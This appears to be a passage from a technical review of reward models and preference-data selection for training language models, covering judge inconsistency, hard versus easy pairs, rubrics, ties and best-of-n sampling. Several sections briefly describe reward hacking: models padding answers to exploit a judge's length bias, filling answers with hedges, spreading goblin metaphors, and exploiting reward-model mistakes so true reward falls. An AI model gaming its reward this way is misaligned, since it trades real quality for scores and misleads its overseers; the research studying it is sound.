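The step credit runs from 0 to 1, so a decisive step can count up to twice as much as an ordinary one. Steps that won later rounds get more credit because they helped beat stronger opponents. The method also turns successful strategies into short written instructions, stores them, and gives the model the most relevant ones on later tasks.

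These changes raised the win rate on travel plans from 35.9% for ArenaRL to 55.4%. They required 248 calls to the judge per training step instead of 240, and about 30% more tokens. Both models skipped the initial training on example plans, so ArenaRL's figure differs from the earlier one. Removing the stored strategies lowered the win rate to 41.2%, and removing the extra credit for steps lowered it to 48.6%. Much of the gain therefore came from reusing the judge's explanations. Other researchers similarly use pairs of strong answers to write better scoring guides.

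### What ranks leave out

Ranks prevent scores from bunching by discarding the sizes of the gaps. In a group of the three answers about the wine stain, C would get a reward of 1, B 0.5 and A 0. C's lead over B would count as much as B's lead over A, which recommends bleach, although the true gaps are 0.4 and 4. Eight equally good answers would get the same set of rewards as seven good answers and one disastrous one.

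A tournament can also amplify noise. If the answers in a group are equally good, their order is arbitrary, but the top-ranked answer still gets an advantage of +1.5 and the bottom-ranked one gets −1.5. Scoring the answers separately would produce no update if all the scores tied. Ranking doesn't filter out these arbitrary verdicts, so ArenaRL's benefit must come from better verdicts on answers that differ in quality.

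Random errors of this kind largely cancel over many groups and mostly waste computing time. A consistent bias does more harm. If a judge favours the longer answer when it finds no other difference, every group of equally good answers pushes the model towards longer answers. One remedy would be to let the judge declare ties and to give tied answers the average of their ranks, so that a group of eight equally good answers would produce no update.

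### When judges contradict themselves

Comparing strong answers directly produces many near-ties, and judges often contradict themselves on these. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges scored each answer separately, and the average gaps between paired answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When the judges had to pick a winner, their choice changed on many questions when they judged again. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that judges of search results changed 24% to 45% of their verdicts when the two texts swapped places. The verdicts that stayed the same were right more than 85% of the time.

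Judges can also contradict themselves across several pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of contradiction. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats or ties with A. In a broken chain of ties, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. As *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes, voting researchers have long known that cycles are common when the options are nearly equal.

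Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, reply that inconsistency on near-ties is normal and does little damage to a ranking. Because the gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning, a reversed verdict changes the evidence by 0.4 for C and B, but by 4 for B and A. A reversal on C and B is ordinary noise that averages out over many comparisons, while one on B and A suggests that something is wrong with the judge.

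In a simulation, every judge agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time, so all of them scored the same on the usual test of a judge, agreement on individual pairs. But judges whose errors fell mostly on clear-cut pairs recovered the human ranking much less well than those whose errors were spread evenly.

Six small judges then compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with each pair presented in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter. Gemma-3-4B was consistent only 22% of the time overall, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent 78% of the time, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

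Across the 12 combinations of judge and data set, consistency on widely separated pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, while consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25. Twelve results are too few to establish either figure precisely, but the difference is large. There were practically no full cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Most of the contradictions were broken chains of ties, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. These can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

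The same reasoning applies to choosing the better of two answers. A wrong choice costs the true gap, so the average loss is

gap × σ(−gap)

This is 0.16 for C and B, 0.28 at a gap of 1.3, and 0.07 for B and A. Errors on moderately close pairs do the most harm, and errors on near-ties do rather less.

Brocai and Becker's reply works best when a ranking contains plenty of clear-cut pairs. They accept that close pairs matter more as judges improve and when developers rank leading models of nearly equal quality. Late in reinforcement learning, a group of answers may contain no clear-cut pairs. A knockout also decides each match with a single comparison, run in both orders, so averaging removes little of the noise.

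Small losses also matter when only small gains are available, as when every choice is between answers like B and C. A judge who is right 60% of the time then achieves only 20% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would, so the model learns at a fifth of the possible speed.

The reply is weakest when a judge's errors consistently favor the same kind of answer. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first answer, but not a preference for length. Brocai and Becker argue that a judge who gets clear-cut pairs right and settles close ones by length is much better than one who gets close pairs right and settles clear-cut ones by length. That is true for ranking a fixed set of essays, but a language model in training can learn to pad its answers.

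Whether a pair is a near-tie also depends on who is judging it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γₖ × (rᵢ − rⱼ))

In a panel of eight judges, estimated sensitivity ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. If the votes on the wine stain came from a judge with a sensitivity of 1, the most sensitive judge would prefer C to B 80% of the time instead of 60%. Establishing their order would then take about 15 votes instead of 150. Even in the clear-cut choice between blotting and bleach, the least sensitive judge would prefer blotting only 55% of the time.

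Treating such judges as equals distorts the ranking, and more data won't correct it. In simulations, the margins of error narrowed around biased estimates as comparisons accumulated. Estimating each judge's sensitivity avoided the bias. On data from Chatbot Arena, it also raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996.

A judge with high sensitivity can still be wrong, however, because sensitivity measures how sharply a judge's verdicts follow the ranking that the model infers from the whole panel. The model assumes that judges make errors independently, so if most of the panel prefers longer answers, the judge with the strongest preference for length could get the most weight. Xu and colleagues leave such shared biases to future work.

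## Whether close pairs help or harm training

Qi and colleagues trained on the tenth of the data with the smallest predicted gaps and beat a random tenth. Gao and colleagues dropped the half with the highest validation loss and beat the full data. These results conflict, because validation loss depends only on the predicted gap:

validation loss = −log σ(predicted gap) = log(1 + e^(−predicted gap))

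The loss is 5.0 at a gap of −5, 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so the smallest gaps always have the highest losses. If both groups had used the same model to compute the gaps, nearly every pair that Qi and colleagues select would be one that Gao and colleagues throw away. (Gao and colleagues average the losses from three models, which could change the order slightly.)

On UltraFeedback, which both groups used, dropping the harder half of the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 7 to 12 points, while choosing the hardest tenth over a random tenth raised it by only 0.9. That 0.9-point gain is smaller than the standard error of a single result, which is about 1.4 points with 805 prompts and a win rate near 18%. Qi and colleagues' evidence from DPO is therefore weak, even though the difference had the same sign on all four data sets. The gains of 1.3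 to 4.0 points in their reward models' accuracy are better evidence.

Qi and colleagues also compared their method with one they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. With a tenth of the data, SDPO matched random selection on one data set and did worse on the other three. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as favouring large gaps and low reward-model uncertainty, and Gao and colleagues' method doesn't use reward-model uncertainty. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs hurts, so a tenth of the data is an unfavourable setting for their method.

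### Which model computes the gap

Gao and colleagues score each pair with models trained on other pairs from the same data set, so a high loss means the pair goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues use an outside model that is already trained, so a low gap means the pair goes against that model's existing preferences. The two methods could select quite different pairs.

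Changing the model within either approach makes little difference. Gao and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter models to order the data for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the ordering still helped, though slightly less than the larger model's own. Qi and colleagues' method worked almost as well with selectors from other families. But neither group tried the other's kind of model. Comparing their two rankings of UltraFeedback would be an easy way to find out how much they really disagree.

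### Wrong labels among the hardest pairs

Both groups rank gaps by signed value, so a pair whose label is confidently contradicted has a large negative gap and counts as very hard for both. Wrong labels could explain why dropping hard pairs helps, but they make the success of Qi and colleagues' subset harder to explain. Its success would be easier to explain if only a few of the gaps were negative.

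Gao and colleagues examined six pairs from Argilla-7k, the cleaner of their two data sets. Two of the three hardest pairs seemed to have the wrong label. In one, the user had asked for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip, and the label favoured an answer that went on to describe the whole coast. The other three pairs, near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to fall, had correct labels but required skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Six examples are too few to prove much, but the hard pairs may be a mixture of correctly labelled pairs that require more skill and, at the far end, mislabelled ones.

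The difficult pairs are not mainly near-ties. When Gao and colleagues split the data into easy, medium and difficult pairs, the score gaps from ArmoRM and GPT-4 overlapped heavily across the three groups. Their result is therefore evidence against training on pairs the model gets wrong, but only weak evidence about pairs with a small true gap.

### Reward models, model size and benchmarks

Another possible explanation is that close pairs help reward models but harm DPO, where likelihood displacement can make the preferred answer less probable. Qi and colleagues' results don't fit this. Compared with training on all the data, their subset did better with DPO than with reward models. But they didn't track the probabilities of the preferred answers, so displacement may still have harmed the DPO models.

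Model size doesn't explain the conflicting results. The main DPO experiments on both sides used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If hard pairs exceed a small model's capacity, they should have done the most harm to Qi and colleagues' reward models, which had only 2 billion parameters. But on all four data sets, those models did better when trained on the hardest tenth of pairs than on a random tenth. Gao and colleagues tested their capacity explanation only with DPO, so it could still hold for DPO.

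The choice of benchmark matters more within each study than between the two studies. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, which uses deliberately tricky comparisons, training on Qi and colleagues' Skywork subset gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for all the data. On reasoning, however, a random tenth of the data did better than the selected tenth for three of the four data sets. Gao and colleagues' filter, which keeps the opposite end of the ranking, also lowered scores on school mathematics. A developer who tested only general conversation would miss the drawbacks of both filters.

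### Subtracting the predicted gap from the scored gap

Huang and colleagues combine the two measures. They favour pairs that a reward model separates widely but the language model does not yet:

alignment potential = |scored gap| − |predicted gap|

Suppose a reward model rates the wine-stain answers at their true rewards, and a new language model predicts no gap between them. The pair of bleach and blotting scores 4 − 0 = 4, so it is worth training on, while the pair of good answers scores only 0.4. Once the language model predicts a gap of 4 between bleach and blotting, that pair's score falls to zero.

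The absolute values guard against wrong labels. Without them, the mislabelled *Zulu Dawn* pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs by each version of the score, GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often on the pairs chosen with absolute values. But this version also skips pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong, and the model might have learned the most from those.

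Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on the top 40% of pairs, ranked by a measure that combines large scored gaps with small predicted gaps. They mainly used SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses the average log probability per token. Compared with training on a random 40%, this selection raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. Selecting only for large scored gaps or only for small predicted gaps also helped.

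Huang and colleagues also proved that always training on the pair with the largest error in its predicted gap takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that the model can adjust every answer separately. In practice, a developer has to choose how much weight to give the predicted gap and the gap it is compared with, because the two have different scales.

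### Choosing a moderately worse answer

In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues directly varied the score gap between the two answers in a pair. They had a model write 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one closest to the average score, and the ones closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then used DPO to train four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 models in all.

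The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the average with one equally far below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing the same winners with losers one standard deviation above the average cut the win rate to 34.6%, so the quality of the winners can't explain the drop.

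The training loss suggests why both extremes did worse. When the best answer was paired with an answer two standard deviations above the average, the loss hardly fell, so the model was failing to learn to tell them apart. When the best answer was paired with the worst, the loss fell furthest, but the resulting model was not the best one, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. None of the 84 models did worse than its starting point, so in this experiment the models learned too little from close pairs but suffered no lasting damage.

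For practical use, they recommend pairing the best of all the answers with the worst of five chosen at random. With 400 answers per prompt, this reached 49.1%, against 42.0% for pairing the best with the worst of all 400. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the best of 400 is about 3 above, so the gap between them is about four, the same as in the best pairing.

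### Measuring a pair's effect on other pairs

A more direct way to value a pair is to ask whether training on it improves predictions on other pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate this from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss:

influence = (average gradient on validation pairs) · (gradient on this pair)

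The dot stands for an inner product. A small training step on the pair lowers the loss on the validation pairs if the influence is positive and raises it if the influence is negative.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. With the lowest third, the loss on 300 test pairs rose and the average predicted gap turned negative. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, as the gaps on a few pairs became very large and many others shrank. Only the middle third produced steady improvement. The researchers suggest that the validation labels are subjective, so the pairs that best match those labels may also match their quirks.

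Calculating influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on Llama-3.2-1B, so they replaced it with two measures that took five minutes. One is the predicted gap, and the other is the loss difference, which is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation pairs. They keep pairs in the middle range on both measures. The table shows how often models trained with DPO beat their starting points on AlpacaEval prompts.

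| Model | All pairs | Middle range of predicted gaps | Middle range of loss differences | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9% | 63.9% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2% | 74.4% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 85.2% |

Filtering by predicted gap alone helped the three small models by 5 to 9 points but did not help the two larger ones. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that larger models can handle harder pairs. But the larger models also had a different judge, and training updated only a small set of added parameters in them, so size may not be the reason.

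Using both filters also beat Huang and colleagues' measure on Llama-3.1-8B, by 87.1% to 80.9%, but on Qwen3-8B-Base the difference was only 0.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B trained only on the discarded pairs still beat its starting point 61.2% of the time.

The predicted gap is also a poor guide if a developer measures it too late in training. On the small Llama model, its correlation with influence reached 0.67 early in training but fell to 0.06 by the fifth pass through the data. By then the model had probably memorised many of the pairs. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring pairs that their models haven't trained on.

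### An experiment that could settle the question

In existing data sets, a negative predicted gap can mean that the label is wrong or that the model has something to learn. An experiment with a known reward could separate the two. Researchers could treat a strong reward model's scores as the true rewards and have the starting model write 200 answers per prompt, as Xiao and colleagues did. That gives 19,900 possible pairs for each prompt, enough to find unusual combinations of gaps. The researchers would then vary five things independently:

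- **True gap:** 0.4, 2 or 4.
- **Predicted gap in favour of the truly better answer:** −2, 0 or 2, measured with a model of the same size trained on other prompts.
- **Wrong labels:** none, or 20% at every true gap.
- **Model size:** 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.
- **Training method:** a separate reward model, DPO, or DPO with an added term for imitating the preferred answer.

This makes 108 combinations, or 324 training runs if each is repeated three times. Every run should use the same number of pairs, with similar topics, answer lengths and winner quality. The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each combination. They should compare language models by true reward at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and reward models by accuracy on new pairs at each true gap. They should also record how similar the two answers are and whether the preferred answer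 becomes less probable.

The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Uncertain pairs teach most (Qi and colleagues) | With correct labels, predicted gaps near 0 beat gaps of 2 at both model sizes |
| Hard pairs exceed the model's capacity (Gao and colleagues) | Predicted gaps of −2 harm the small model even with correct labels, and harm the large one less |
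| Wrong labels cause the harm (Lin and colleagues) | Close pairs do harm only when some labels are wrong |
| DPO's loss causes the harm (Razin and colleagues, Pang and colleagues) | Pairs of similar answers do harm under plain DPO but not with the other two methods |
| The model should learn what it is missing (Huang and colleagues) | A true gap of 4 with a predicted gap of 0 works best |

The most informative pairs would have a true gap of 4, a predicted gap of −2 and a correct label, meaning that the model prefers the worse answer. Qi and colleagues' selection rule would choose these pairs first, while Gao and colleagues' would exclude them. If training on them improves the 8-billion-parameter model but harms the 1-billion-parameter one, model capacity is the better explanation for the harm in earlier experiments. If it improves both, that harm probably came from wrong labels or from DPO's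 loss.

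## Whether finer ranking of the best answers improves the trained model

As a language model improves, more of its answers resemble B and C, the two good ones about the wine stain. Developers then have to decide how much effort to spend ranking the good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mistakes in scoring the best answers do the most damage in reinforcement learning, so the reward model should learn to tell those answers apart. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replies in effect that many of those answers are equally good, and that training exploits meaningless score differences.

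### Why errors at the top count most

The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so high scores have far more influence than low ones. To work out what happens when the scores are wrong, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An answer with a true reward of 0.9 is then better than 90% of what the starting model writes. The reward model gives out the same set of scores but may give them to the wrong answers. Write t(u) for the true reward of the answer that receives score u. The trained model then beats the starting model at the rate

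win rate = ∫₀¹ t(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Ranking mistakes move scores between answers but don't change how the scores are distributed, so the KL divergence depends only on β. The mistakes lower the win rate without reducing how far the model moves.

When β is 0.1, the trained model takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half. Reversing the order of the bottom tenth has practically no effect on the win rate. Reversing the top tenth lowers it about 8,100 times as much, but still by only one percentage point, from 90% to 89%. This loss grows as β shrinks, and at 0.01 the same reversal lowers the win rate from 99% to 91%.

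Swapping the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1% of answers is a much worse mistake. The win rate falls from 90% to 81% when β is 0.1, and from 99% to 36% when β is 0.01. The theorem covers both mistakes, but only the first is a failure to tell excellent answers from great ones, since the second is a failure to notice bad answers.

The even spread of true rewards also favours fine ranking from the start, because no two answers tie and moving from the 95th percentile to the 96th raises the true reward as much as moving from the 5th to the 6th. If the top tenth of answers were all equally good, reversing their order would do no harm.

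### Rubrics built from pairs of great answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. An answer's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by adding or rewriting criteria to distinguish between two answers. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more diverse set of great answers came from 16 leading models. When there were several rounds of refinement, each round used the two answers that scored highest on the current rubric.

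One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Both great answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added criteria for recommending urgent imaging and for noting that other nerves may be affected, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The imaging criterion plausibly reflects a real difference in the quality of the advice, but it's less clear that the criterion about other nerves does.

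The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. In the table, accuracy is how often a rubric's ranking of two answers matched GPT-4.1's. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the model, and the weaker pairs came from the base model. The win rate is measured against Qwen3-8B on health questions. HealthBench grades medical answers against criteria from experts.

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Health win rate | HealthBench |
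|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. A rubric that ties on 40% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest would score 48%. The rise from 40.3% to 49.2% could therefore come partly from breaking ties rather than from ordering answers better. This scoring also penalises a rubric for giving two equally good answers the same score.

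Using better answers helps less than the whole table suggests. Replacing one good pair with one great pair raised the win rate by 4.1 percentage points on health questions, 3.1 on finance, and 3.3 and 0.3 on two sets of general prompts. The larger gains came from using four great pairs, but there was no version with four good pairs to compare against, so some of the improvement may come from extra rounds of refinement. The rubrics that were most accurate on strong pairs also didn't produce the best model.

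Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that the rater's preferences would match in training and testing. The trained model may therefore have learned only to write answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Its higher score on HealthBench is the best evidence against this.

Comparing great answers did not help every kind of reward model. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model trained with it won 22.4% of health comparisons, against 26.8% when the base model had written the pairs. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing. An explicit criterion such as "recommends urgent imaging" is harder to confuse with style.

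The choice of prompts matters too. For one of the general sets, the researchers kept only prompts that could have an objectively better answer and left out creative writing. Refinement with four diverse pairs raised the win rate by 8.4 points on that set, compared with 5.4 on the other general set. The sets differ in other ways, but fine distinctions should help most where the answers really do differ in quality.

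### When equally good answers get different scores

Some prompts have many equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues use the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", to which any of six players is a correct answer. They measure a reward model in two ways, treating any difference in score up to a tolerance ε as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(a scores more than ε above b, given that a is better)

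specificity = P(the scores differ by at most ε, given that a and b are equally good)

Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability. With a tolerance of 3 points, the reward model Skywork V1 separated 10 of the 12 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, a discriminative ability of 83%. By the paper's count, it treated only 4 of the 16 equally good pairs as ties, a specificity of 25%. For example, Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so their names are equally good answers, but Skywork V1 scored them at −8.2 and −1.7.

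The next table shows the advantages that GRPO would assign in training, based on ArmoRM's scores, if the eight answers formed one group. The last column shows the advantages if every correct answer scored 1 and every wrong one 0 instead.

| Answer | Correct? | ArmoRM score | Advantage from ArmoRM | Advantage from correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 | +1.90 | +0.58 |
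| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 | −0.63 | −1.73 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 | −0.83 | +0.58 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 | −0.83 | −1.73 |

With ArmoRM's scores, training would make three correct answers less probable, and would push harder against Farah, who won, than against Sock, who didn't.

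*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for this problem in a section called Ties. The section has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the right answers. In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, Skywork V1 met the first requirement on 99% of the prompts but the second on only 52%.

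It's less clear that a good Ties score leads to a better language model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks. Ties scores predicted the results less well than the benchmark's overall score did. They attribute this to the tasks not testing the skill that Ties measures.

However, training can amplify a small and meaningless preference. Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models from comparisons that mostly favoured answers that followed instructions, but 10% or 20% of the comparisons favoured hedged over confident wording in equally correct answers. With the 20% mixture, the language model at first followed instructions better, then got worse as it filled its answers with "possibly". Asked a riddle about a place that is hard to leave, it replied that it was "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino."

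Something similar happened in OpenAI's released models which, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), increasingly used goblins and gremlins as metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the metaphors to other modes. One such metaphor hardly makes an answer worse, so a rater comparing single answers would have had little reason to object.

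Forcing a choice between equally good answers can create these preferences. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a training method that labelled two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", as winner and loser because their scores differed by 0.25. The reward model could learn to tell them apart only by their wording. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead trains on ties chosen to weaken a model's reliance on such features, which goes further than letting raters declare a tie.

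### Merging scores that are close together

Viswanathan and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a few levels. Their theory assumes that true quality comes in whole steps and that the reward model's errors never exceed half a step. If the errors are spread evenly within that range, the average of discriminative ability and specificity can't exceed 5/6 with the raw scores, whatever tolerance a developer chooses. Converting the scores to levels, with a cut-off halfway between neighbouring levels, lets both measures reach 100%.

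This works because the theory assumes that a worse answer never outscores a better one. Both reward models violated that assumption on the Wimbledon prompt by scoring Sock above Farah, an error that no cut-off can correct. The theory also assumes that differences within a step don't matter, so small real improvements are lost along with false ones.

In practice, nobody knows where the cut-offs should go, so the method estimates them:

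1. The reward model scores each answer four times while a random 2% of its network is switched off. The variation between these scores gives a rough measure of its uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers, the method calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a set amount, Δ.
3. It groups answers so that this probability is high for every pair in a group. For Skywork, Δ was 10 points and the required probability was 80%.
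4. Each group gets a whole-number reward according to its rank.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10 means odds of 22,000 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, so treating it as a possible tie implies that Skywork's scores are extremely overconfident. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ using only 13 handwritten prompts. Scoring each answer more times didn't improve the results, which suggests that the choice of Δ matters more than the estimate of uncertainty. A reward model can also be consistently wrong. If it reliably scores hedged answers 15 points higher, this method won't treat that gap as a tie.

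On the Ties prompts, grouping raised specificity for all four reward models tested, but sometimes made other measures much worse. For GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, while discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. The share of prompts on which every right answer scored above every wrong one fell from 83% to 35%.

The training results are more encouraging. In the hedging experiment, grouping limited the hedging and preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction-following. Grouped rewards beat the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14.

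Some of those gains were only smaller losses of accuracy during training. With GRM and a low KL penalty, training on the original scores lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 47.2% to 39.5%. Grouped rewards gave 45.9%, which was still below the starting point. The finding that grouping never did clearly worse is also weaker than it sounds, because each average comes from only three runs. With Skywork V2 and a higher KL penalty, MATH accuracy was 51.6% with the original scores and 33.4% with grouped ones. This difference counted as insignificant because one grouped run failed badly, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points.

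### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Merging scores has another possible cost. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They measure the spread by the variance of the scores. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

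1 / variance^(1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. If a model is equally likely to write two answers, with scores of 4 and 4.4, the variance is 0.04. Scores of 2 and 6 would put them in the same order with a variance of 4.

In their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM to supply the true rewards and trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, all adjusted to a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had been squeezed together to a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, although those models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward itself.

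After one pass, the variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and variance combined with accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models reached their limit sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell as the language model exploited their mistakes.

Malik and colleagues also found that greater reward model accuracy has limited value beyond a certain point. They used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, and the language models trained with those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* performed about equally well. The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model or trained on different kinds of prompts, which produced much worse language models.

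Viswanathan and colleagues reply to Razin and colleagues that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Total variance has two parts:

variance = variance between levels of quality + average variance within a level

Only score differences between better and worse answers teach the model to write better ones. If a model wrote the eight Wimbledon answers equally often, 82% of the variance in ArmoRM's scores would come from differences between equally good answers. Giving equally good answers the same score would remove that variance without losing any useful signal. Tournament rewards keep the same spread however little the answers differ.

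The argument that small score differences slow learning applies less to GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so shrinking all the differences within a group by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged. The greater danger is that small false differences count as much as large real ones.

### Bad answers with top scores

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* implies that a bad answer with a top score does much more harm than a great answer ranked above an excellent one. Best-of-n sampling makes it possible to check how often this happens. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers whose score is at percentile u. Picking the top-scoring of N answers then gives an average quality of

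∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

With 64 answers, about half of the picks come from the top 1% of scores, so errors in that range can seriously worsen the result even when the reward model's average accuracy is high. Generating more answers makes the result worse only if Q falls at the top of the score range.

Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers with scores in the top eighth were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The other six all involved writing code. In one, using the reward model Starling-7B to pick from 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than taking one at random. But ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of answers would help.

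Larger samples may reveal more failures. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used pools of 10,000 answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so wrong answers could dominate among the highest scores. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew.

These studies support the idea that a reward model should score the best answers accurately, but they only test whether an answer is right or wrong. A reward model could do well on these tests without being able to tell which of two very good answers is better.

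### Telling a small real difference from none

Zhang and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues both want to separate answers that really differ in quality and score the rest equally. Zhang and colleagues start with short rubrics, which produce too many ties, and refine them to break those ties. Viswanathan and colleagues start with ordinary reward models, which almost never produce a tie. The two papers disagree about how often two strong answers differ in quality, but neither measures it. Zhang and colleagues count every tie as a mistake when they calculate accuracy, while Viswanathan and colleagues' results on the Ties prompts are based on the assumption that all right answers are equally good.

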